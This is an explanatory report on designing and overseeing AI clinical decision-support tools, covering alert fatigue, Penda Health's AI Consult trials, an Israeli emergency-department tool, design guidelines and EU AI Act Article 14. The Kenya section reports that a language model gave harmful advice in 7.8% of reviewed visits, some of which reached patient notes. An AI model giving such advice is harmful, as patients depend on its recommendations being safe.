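People who see too many unhelpful warnings start to dismiss them without reading, which is called alert fatigue. How many warnings are false depends on the threshold at which the tool gives a warning and on prevalence, the share of cases that have a problem:

false share = (1 − p) × f / [ p × s + (1 − p) × f ]

Here p is the prevalence, s is the share of problem cases that trigger a warning, and f is the share of problem-free cases that trigger one. Lowering the threshold raises both s and f.

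Suppose a strict threshold catches 50% of problems and gives a warning in 1% of problem-free cases, while a loose one catches 80% and gives a warning in 5%. These are the results for 10,000 cases:

| Prevalence | Threshold | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | Strict | 30 | 99 | 77% |
| 0.6% | Loose | 48 | 497 | 91% |
| 20% | Strict | 1,000 | 80 | 7% |
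| 20% | Loose | 1,600 | 400 | 20% |

Cancer prevalence in a screening programme is about 0.6%. At that level, the loose threshold finds 18 more problems but adds about 400 false warnings. Where problems are common, the same change finds 600 more and adds only 320 false warnings. A threshold that works well in a clinic where many patients are sick could therefore be useless in screening.

A second-look prompt makes the ratio of correct to false warnings worse, because the person has already found most of the problems. The better the staff are, the less often a prompt identifies something they missed. If a radiologist detects 48 of the 60 cancers in this example, only 12 remain among the scans she passes. A strict threshold that catches half of them gives 6 correct warnings and still almost 100 false ones.

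PRAIM's figures fit this pattern. Only 9% of the prompts led to a cancer diagnosis, although some of the rejected ones may also have been right. Yet radiologists accepted nearly half, so they can't have been dismissing them automatically. One likely reason is that the prompts were rare, at about four a week for a radiologist who reads 500 women's scans in that time. Radiologists in screening are also used to most suspicious findings turning out to be harmless. Warnings can therefore be tolerable even when 91% are false, if they are infrequent and quick to check, and if a correct one matters a great deal.

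### A traffic light in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. In 2024 Penda gave the officers AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to review their notes. At first they had to click a button to request a review, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

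*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) examined 1,469 records from July to September of that year. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of them. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 cases (7.8%), and 67 of the harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes. But in 118 cases, the model's advice completely removed a risk from the clinician's original notes.

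Penda's own audit of 100 cases had found no unsafe advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of finding none would be about one in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards or looked at different kinds of visits.

In January 2025 Penda introduced a new version, which Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. It runs in the background. Each time the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the history, the tests ordered, the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a written reason and a suggested action:

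- Green appears as a tick and means there is no concern.
- Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red opens a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can proceed without changing anything. The tool doesn't require a reason or approval, as some override rules in child protection do.

Much of the design work concerned timing. Penda had tried running the check when the patient left the room for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward. Early versions also showed nothing when the model had no concerns, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. The green tick solved that problem. In another early version, acknowledging a red alert started a new check of half-finished notes, which could produce another red alert and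 repeat the cycle.

Penda set the threshold by describing to the model, with examples, what should count as red, rather than by choosing a number. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, stayed red because a clinician needs them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Incomplete histories had also triggered red alerts. Those alerts were reasonable, but preventing them all would have required Penda's staff to drastically change how they took notes, so Penda relaxed that rule.

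Warnings were far more common in the clinics than in German breast screening. When the new version arrived, at least one part of the record was marked red on its first check in 45% of visits, about fifty times the rate of prompts in PRAIM. Some clinicians complained of alert fatigue. One said that giving a single immediate dose triggered a red alert for incomplete treatment.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would have missed it on any other day and credited the tool with helping her. One case can't show how often the tool helps in this way.

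### Installing the tool and getting people to use it

Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the new version. The study covers nearly 40,000 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. The table shows how much less often the panel found errors in the notes of clinicians with the tool.

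| Reduction in errors | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

During the first month, clinicians received training and were then largely left to use the tool as they wished. They ended 35–40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same rate as in the control group, where the software calculated the colours but didn't display them. Showing the warnings therefore barely changed how often clinicians dealt with the problems.

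In March, Penda started coaching. Respected colleagues explained the tool at each clinic, and clinicians discussed real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert. Penda told all clinicians with the tool how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their peers, which surprised many of them. The unresolved rate fell to 20%, while the control group's stayed at about 40%.

The improvement cannot all be attributed to coaching, because the later period also had a better tool. During the first month, Penda was still revising the model's instructions, and responses were often slow until engineers brought the average below three seconds. Red alerts did not appear reliably. An infant with low oxygen died that month after the model produced several red alerts recommending oxygen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The confidence intervals for the two periods also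 overlap. For treatment errors, they run from −3% to 11% in the first month and from 7% to 18% afterwards.

The unresolved rate is a kind of override rate, and rewarding people for lowering it is risky. A clinician can turn a red light green by giving better care, but also by adding a sentence to the notes. The physicians' ratings are some protection against this, although they too saw only the notes. They also show how much the colours meant:

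| Final colour | Errors in diagnosis | Errors in treatment | Errors in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

A red light indicated trouble with diagnosis and treatment, but the colour carried no information for tests, so Penda had little reason to push clinicians to clear alerts about tests.

Clinicians may also have learned from the warnings. The share of visits with a red result on the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 45–50% in the control group. Clinicians with the tool were either avoiding mistakes before it could point them out or learning to write notes that the model would not flag.

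Errors remained common with the tool. The reported reductions imply that physician raters found treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with 57% without it. Two raters reviewing the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

Visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. About eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients have no follow-up data.

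### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began four days after the rollout ended. It randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI provided computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the analysis. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

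Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the estimate instead favoured the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group.

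Neither estimate is statistically significant. The adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial was planned to be large enough to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. The result makes an effect that large unlikely, but a smaller benefit remains possible.

As in the earlier study, the notes improved. A panel of Kenyan family physicians rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool, with odds ratios around 1.7. But the study found no clear improvement in the specific decisions it checked, such as antibiotics for fever, malaria drugs, or the diagnosis of high blood pressure. This may be because some of these groups were small, or the tool may have improved what clinicians wrote down more than what they did. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents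 per patient, one sign of a real change in care, while the model cost 4 cents.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 28%. So false warnings can't be the main reason clinicians ignored so much of the advice. They may have had too many warnings or too little time, or wanted to avoid reopening a plan they had already explained to the patient.

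The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it was closer to the rollout's first month than to the coached period. It may also have understated the tool's effect. If the researchers assigned clinicians without regard to the earlier groups, about half of the control group had just spent eleven weeks with the tool and may have kept some of the habits they learned. Colleagues in the same clinic could also share advice between the groups. Penda could test whether coaching makes the tool useful to patients by giving everyone the tool and randomising the coaching.

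### A tool that doctors had to open

AI Consult's first version depended on clinicians asking for advice. Doctors can stop using such a tool as their shifts progress, as a 2026 trial in an Israeli emergency department found. The trial, published in Nature Medicine, tested Shaked, a system that suggests diagnoses and treatments. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results.

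A four-week study of 1,138 patients compared an emergency unit that had the tool with a parallel unit that did not. Experts rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% of cases over the study. Within shifts, the odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28% with each additional hour at work.

Suppose a doctor opens the tool for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, which is odds of 1.5. The odds are multiplied by 0.72 each hour, so after four hours they are 1.5 × 0.72⁴ = 0.40, a probability of 29%. After eight hours the probability is 10%. A tool used this way gives the least help to patients who arrive when doctors are most tired.

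Yesil attributes the change over a shift to fatigue, but the department may also get busier, or doctors may spend the last hours finishing cases they have already thought through. The decline over four weeks could be the novelty wearing off. The odds of doctors using the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they seem to have chosen the cases where they expected it to be worth the effort.

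Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. In Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), the developers say Shaked has cut the time to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes. The trial found consultations about nine minutes faster, but the difference could be due to chance. The developers' figures cover a longer period and may measure something different, but they are much weaker evidence than the trial because they have no comparison group.

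Warnings that appear automatically avoid part of this problem because a tired doctor doesn't have to remember to ask for them, but she may still not read them. Neither PRAIM nor the Kenyan studies report whether people accepted fewer warnings late in a shift, although researchers could check this in the software's logs. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that only six reported how often clinicians used the tool and only four reported how often they overrode its alerts.

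### An explanation for the cases in dispute

In both PRAIM and AI Consult, the explanation is part of the warning. The mark on the mammogram shows the radiologist where to look, which avoids a second search of all four images. A clinical officer who sees a red light can learn from the written reason whether she forgot to record a temperature or prescribed a dangerous drug.

People also see the explanation when they disagree with the model, which is when participants in the student-dropout experiment paid most attention to its output. A mark on every mammogram would mostly distract radiologists on scans that nobody disputes. It could also do harm, as the heatmaps did when they led eye doctors to see disease in healthy eyes. PRAIM's software marked only scans that the model rated highly suspicious, and only after the radiologist had judged them normal.

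When the person and the model disagree, the explanation should help the person work out which is right. The mark on the mammogram seems to do this fairly well, since radiologists rejected about half of the prompts and the recalls that followed from the rest found cancer unusually often. Written advice is harder to judge. A clinician can check a statement about the patient's oxygen level against the monitor, but she may have no quick way to check a claim about a drug. Written suggestions can also introduce mistakes, as the harmful recommendations that reached the final notes in 2024 show.

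None of these studies compared the same warning with and without its explanation, so part of the benefit may come from being asked to look again. Even random highlights made people better at judging hotel reviews. Researchers could test this on stored mammograms with known outcomes. When a radiologist clears a scan that the model flags as suspicious, the prompt would either mark the region or only ask for a second look. A few prompts on randomly chosen scans would show how many cancers radiologists find just by looking twice.

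A tool that explains itself only when it disagrees doesn't help when the person and the model make the same mistake. In the Kenyan rollout, physicians found treatment errors in a third of the visits that ended with a green light for treatment. In those visits the clinician had seen a tick, which could easily have made her more confident in the wrong plan. Penda needed to show clinicians that the check had finished so they would stop waiting for a warning, but a neutral message could have done that without suggesting that the treatment was right.

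## What practitioner guidance and oversight law ask for

Penda worked out much of AI Consult's design by trial and error. A team building a new tool can start with published design guides, and in the European Union it may soon have to satisfy a law on human oversight. Most of the advice in these guides rests on design experience and user research, so it is useful to check it against the experiments on actual decisions.

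### Four design guides

Google's People + AI Research team (PAIR) published the *People + AI Guidebook* in 2019 and last updated it in 2021. The guidebook advises designers of AI products to map how people do a job now before deciding what AI should add. Its chapter *Explainability + Trust* sets the goal of calibrated trust, which means that users rely on the system in some situations and double-check it in others.

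Google PAIR recommends partial explanations for most products, covering only what matters for the user's decision. A plant identification app might explain that a leaf isn't maple because it lacks five points, and leave out the rest of the calculation. PAIR also recommends telling users what information the app lacks. In one example, a running app warns that its evening routes don't take street lighting into account.

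When the model's confidence is low, designers can show an N-best list of its most likely answers. Google PAIR advises teams to test whether to show confidence at all. Users can't act on the difference between 85.8% and 87%, and they may accept a wrong answer if the confidence shown is misleadingly high. Users should also keep some control, such as the ability to correct the system or, after a high-risk error, to do the task by hand again.

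Google Cloud launched a product for explaining predictions in November 2019 (SiliconANGLE, 2019). The accompanying white paper lists pitfalls of human analysis and describes feature attributions as a complement to human judgement. Google Cloud's current documentation, *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI*, warns that attributions reveal only the patterns a model has found in its data and can't detect fundamental relationships.

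Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), by Saleema Amershi and colleagues, lists 18 short rules for designers, such as making clear what a system can do and how well, timing its interventions to fit the user's task, and making it easy to dismiss or correct. In a test of whether designers could understand and use the rules, 49 design practitioners applied them to 20 popular products. The test didn't measure whether people make better decisions with products that follow the rules.

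*Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, published in 2020 by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, lists six things an organisation may need to explain: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, what data went into it, and what the organisation did about fairness, safety and wider impact. These explanations are mainly for the person affected. Someone who has been refused a benefit needs to know the grounds in order to appeal, even if the same explanation would not have made the official's decision more accurate. Experiments that measure only staff accuracy therefore can't show that such explanations are useless.

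### The recommendations against the evidence

The experiments and deployments described in the earlier sections bear on most of the advice to designers:

| Recommendation | Relevant finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Map the existing workflow (Google) | Poor lighting, slow uploads and a referral rule obstructed screening in Thailand | Supported by observation, not by experiment |
| Tell users what data the model lacks (Google) | Allegheny screeners overrode scores using facts the tool didn't have | Plausible but untested |
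| Make clear how well the system performs (Microsoft) | A record on similar cases improved decisions, but overall accuracy alone did not | Supported if the record is specific |
| Give reasons when the stakes are high (Google) | Written reasons helped with LSAT problems, but heatmaps gave clinicians no clear protection from a biased model | Mixed |
| Explain in response to a user's action (Google) | German radiologists found 204 cancers after prompts that marked a region on scans they had cleared | Promising, but nobody tested the mark separately |
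| Show several answers when confidence is low (Google) | Lists that varied in length beat lists that always had three answers | Partly supported |
| Test before showing confidence (Google) | Confidence helped in a study of diabetic meals but made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis | Supported |
| Make the system easy to dismiss (Microsoft) | Free overrides worked in Colorado, but most bail judges overrode badly | Depends on the staff |
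| Automate more when trust is high (Google) | The people who trusted a tool most did worst when it was wrong | Contradicted |

The last row needs context because Google PAIR recommends more automation when trust is high or the risk of error is low. Automating when the risk is low is sensible, but under the trust condition a team could automate a task because users had become complacent.

The advice on N-best lists is better than Google PAIR's reason for it, which is that several options should prompt users to rely on their own judgement. A list can instead reinforce a wrong first answer, and radiologists were more likely to follow a language model's wrong suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses. The experiment on variable lists also did not establish whether a list is better than a single answer.

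Google PAIR also writes that the best partnerships between people and AI make better decisions than either could alone. That is true of the best ones, but on average people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. A team that assumes its product will be an exception may never compare it with the model alone.

A more practical weakness is that none of the sample questions Google PAIR suggests for user research checks whether the user made the right decision. They include how much people trust a recommendation, what would increase their trust, and how satisfied they are with the explanation. Answers about trust may not reveal bad decisions, since clinicians who trusted a language model's wrong recommendations less still accepted half of them.

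Suppose a team tests two designs on 40 cases with known answers, 30 with right advice and 10 with wrong advice. These numbers are invented:

| | Average trust (1–5) | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 4.3 | 27 of 30 | 2 of 10 | 29 of 40 |
| Design B | 3.6 | 26 of 30 | 6 of 10 | 32 of 40 |

A team that asked only about trust would choose design A. Satisfaction still matters, because doctors may stop opening a tool they find tiresome, as they did in the Israeli emergency department, but it can't replace the measure in the last column.

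### What clinicians asked for

*Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions* (Jacobs, He and colleagues, 2021) reports what primary care clinicians wanted from a tool for choosing antidepressants. The tool estimated how likely a patient was to drop out of treatment and suggested suitable drugs. Ten clinicians discussed rough prototypes, and eight, including four of the first ten, later tried a working version.

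The first prototype included a chart of feature attributions, and the clinicians saw little use for it. One said the features felt "a little random" and doubted they would change what he or she did. Appointments last about 20 minutes, and none of the clinicians wanted to spend part of that time deciding whether to trust a particular prediction. They wanted to decide once whether to trust the tool, based on randomised trials, a medical society's endorsement and their colleagues' experience. The researchers replaced the chart with a link to information about how they had validated the model.

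The clinicians wanted to know what to do next. A high dropout score was useful because they could respond with an earlier appointment, a phone call from a pharmacist or a slower increase in the dose. A "stability" score, which estimated whether a patient would stay on the same drug, was less useful and possibly harmful. One clinician worried that a patient with a reassuring score might suffer side effects at home without getting in touch. The clinicians also wanted to compare drugs side by side and adjust the suggestions to the patient's concerns.

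The clinicians' attitude to explanations changed when the tool's output surprised them. It gave a high dropout risk to a patient who seemed healthy and reliable, and it favoured nortriptyline, an older drug that one clinician would rarely consider even as a third choice. Some clinicians re-examined the case, but most abandoned the recommendation. Jacobs and colleagues therefore propose explanations on demand that show how and why a prediction departs from standard care. The clinicians asked for causes they could act on, which feature attributions don't provide.

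This proposal fits the evidence that people pay most attention to an explanation when they disagree with the model. Showing the explanation only on demand is doubtful, though, because Penda's clinicians often skipped the review when they had to click a button for it. A busy clinician may never open the explanation that would have changed her mind. A tool could instead show a short explanation automatically whenever its recommendation departs from the guideline, but nobody has compared the two approaches.

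Deciding only once whether to trust a tool is also risky, because it doesn't help clinicians tell the tool's good advice from its bad. Jacobs and colleagues recognise this and conclude that developers must work out in advance when a tool is likely to err and when to keep it hidden.

A short explanation can also be unsafe. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a related experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. Their accuracy fell significantly when they saw wrong recommendations with limited but easily understood explanations.

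Mingels and Penders (2026) found similar wishes among clinicians when they re-analysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing work, whereas the experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance. Clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, but reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors and uncertainty. No change to the explanation would provide that support, but a hospital could help by naming someone to call when the tool seems wrong.

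Both studies are small and record clinicians' preferences, so they don't show that clinicians would decide better with the tools they described. The clinicians' comments on workflow are probably more reliable than their preferences about explanations, because they know from experience how long an appointment lasts and who can phone a patient.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including human oversight under Article 14. Companies can't avoid these requirements by leaving the final decision to a person, because the European Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The Commission says in the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) that they are not binding and that it will publish other guidelines on how to meet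 the requirements.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* gives recruitment as an example of the first group and medical devices of the second.

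The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management, so developers still lack an official standard for what counts as effective oversight.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page has five paragraphs. The first requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under the second, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. The third requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation using it) to carry out, or both.

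The fourth paragraph is the most relevant to decision support. "As appropriate and proportionate", the people who oversee a system must be able to do five things:

- (a) Understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results. Allegheny's faulty scores show why this matters.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias. The Act singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions.
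- (c) Interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. This doesn't oblige a provider to attach an explanation to every prediction. A hospital might satisfy it better by telling nurses how often patients with a given score came back.
- (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene, or stop the system safely. For a risk score, stopping is technically easy, but staff need to know how to work without it.

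The fifth paragraph applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

Awareness of automation bias is the weakest of the five requirements in paragraph four, because someone can know about the bias and still look less carefully at a scan that the software has labelled normal. The EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to a system's failures during training reduced the bias. This suggests that practice on wrong recommendations would reduce the bias more than a warning in a manual. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also examines the uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers.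 A provider can supply the warning, but the hospital deploying the system decides how many patients each nurse has to discharge in a morning.

Article 14 doesn't mention who should judge first or whether staff ever learn the outcome. Its general wording allows different workflows, which is reasonable because the best order depends so much on the task. But a provider could also nominally offer all five abilities in a workflow that makes decisions worse.

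### When people can override but don't, or shouldn't

Poland's job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers were allowed to change the category. The EDPS reports that advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

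An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this as a reason to question how independent the officers' judgement was. The rate justifies an investigation, but it can't show whether officers judged independently unless there is also a record of what they thought before they saw the recommendation.

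The EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight, based on work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. People need a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the output, the freedom to act on their judgement, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish advisers could intervene, but they often lacked both the information and the freedom.

A study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, illustrates the fourth. In its experiments, 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending received recommendations either from an AI system designed to reduce bias or from one without that safeguard. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so a clearer override button would not have made their decisions fairer.

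Even these four conditions don't guarantee good overrides. The bail judges had full authority and showed no sign of bad intentions, but most of them still overrode badly. Oversight requires a formal power to override, but an organisation also has to find out whether its staff's overrides are better than the recommendations they replace.

EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns some of this into practical measures. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance. Its items include a maximum workload per shift, authority for staff to halt the system without fear of reprisal, a record of every override, and a procedure for cases where staff disagree with a high-confidence output. It also includes periodic tests of staff working without the system and audits of a sample of decisions, for instance 10%.

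The checklist includes confidence scores as a standard part of the display, but the evidence on them is mixed, so Google PAIR's advice to test them first is better. The checklist also suggests override frequency as a performance indicator, which is useful for monitoring but shouldn't become a target.

The checklist has no item for telling staff what happened to the people they decided about, and Microsoft's guidelines on feedback cover what users tell the system instead. The closest example in the European guidance is airport screening software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. This works because the right answer is already known. A hospital can do something similar with past patients' records.

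### A specification for a readmission score

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts whether a patient will return unplanned within 30 days of going home. The hospital discharges 1,000 patients a month, and 150 of them return. It can offer some patients extra follow-up: a phone call within two days, a pharmacist's review of their medication and an appointment within a week. The numbers are invented. The rules below are one reasonable design, but nobody has tested them as a whole.

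| Part of the workflow | Rule |
|---|---|
| Before launch | The model runs silently for six months while staff work as usual. |
| Role | The score can recommend extra follow-up. It can't book, cancel or delay anything. |
| Order | The nurse first records "standard" or "extra" follow-up. A prompt appears only if she chose "standard" and the score is in the top 10%. |
| Display | The prompt shows how often similar patients returned, up to three facts from the record with links to the original entries, what the model doesn't know, and the recommended follow-up. |
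| Override record | The nurse chooses "change", "keep" or "decide later". "Keep" requires a short, specific reason. The software saves her first judgement, the score, the model version, her response and the follow-up the patient received. |
| Escalation | If she keeps "standard" for a patient in the top 2%, a second nurse decides without seeing the score or the first answer. If nobody is free, the patient goes home on time with extra follow-up. |
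| Faults | If data are missing, the screen shows "no score" and the nurse's judgement stands. Any nurse can report a fault, and a named clinician on each shift can switch the prompts off. |
| Feedback | Nurses practise each month on past cases with known outcomes, some of them with wrong scores. Each ward also sees how many of its patients returned, grouped by the nurse's decision and the model's score. |
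| Measures | The main measure is unplanned returns to any hospital within 30 days. The hospital also tracks deaths, emergency visits, staff time and differences between groups of patients. |

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) would class the tool as advisory decision support because of the rule on the score's role. If the software prepared the appointment order for the nurse to confirm, it would move up a level on their scale, and she would have to give explicit, informed approval for each patient. In the EU, the hospital would also have to find out whether the score counts as a medical device. If it does and is high-risk, Article 14 will apply from August 2028.

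The nurse judges first because she may know things that the model doesn't, such as whether the patient has help at home. Judging first could make her stick to her answer, as the veterinary radiologists did, so the prompt gives reasons and requires a response. No prompt appears when she chooses extra follow-up for a low-risk patient, since a mistake in that direction leads to little more than an unneeded phone call and appointment. If the follow-up team ran out of capacity, the hospital would have to reconsider leaving out that prompt.

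The top 10% contains 100 patients a month. If nurses already choose extra follow-up for 60 of them, the prompt appears for the other 40, a little more than once a day across the hospital. That should be rare enough to avoid alert fatigue. The hospital should not label patients outside the top 10% "low risk", because the label could discourage nurses from looking further.

The prompt might tell the nurse that 70 of the last 200 similar patients returned. The hospital should calculate this rate from patients who had standard follow-up, such as those from the silent period. Otherwise, successful follow-up would lower the rate and make the model look less accurate than it is. The software can use feature attributions to choose the three facts, but the nurse sees the facts themselves, such as two admissions since June or a new blood thinner. The links let her check for mistakes like the missing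 records in Allegheny County.

The "decide later" option separates postponement from disagreement, which the kidney-disease alert did not do. The second nurse works without seeing the first answer because people find it easier to correct a colleague's mistake than their own. This rule covers at most 20 patients a month and probably far fewer, so it takes little staff time. The hospital shouldn't require a supervisor's approval for other overrides unless its own data show that the model is more accurate than the nurses when the two disagree.

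The nurses would learn little from feedback on individual patients. Almost two in three patients with a 35% risk stay out of hospital, so one good outcome doesn't show that the nurse was right to reject the prompt. She also can't tell whether extra follow-up made the difference, the same problem that misled the physicians in the fictitious-drug experiment. The practice cases avoid part of the problem if they come from patients who had standard follow-up and if the nurse sees results for a group of similar patients.

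To find out whether the prompts help, the hospital could show them for a random half of the eligible patients. Suppose 35% of the 40 patients eligible each month would otherwise be readmitted, which is 14 patients, and extra follow-up prevents one in five of these readmissions. Even if nurses accepted the prompts for all 40 patients, the follow-up would prevent only about three of the hospital's 150 monthly readmissions, or about one for every 14 patients followed up.

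A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that effect would need about 700 patients in each group, which would take this hospital almost three years. If nurses accepted only half of the prompts, the effect would be half as large and the trial would take about 12 years. Ten hospitals of the same size could finish the longer trial in about 15 months.
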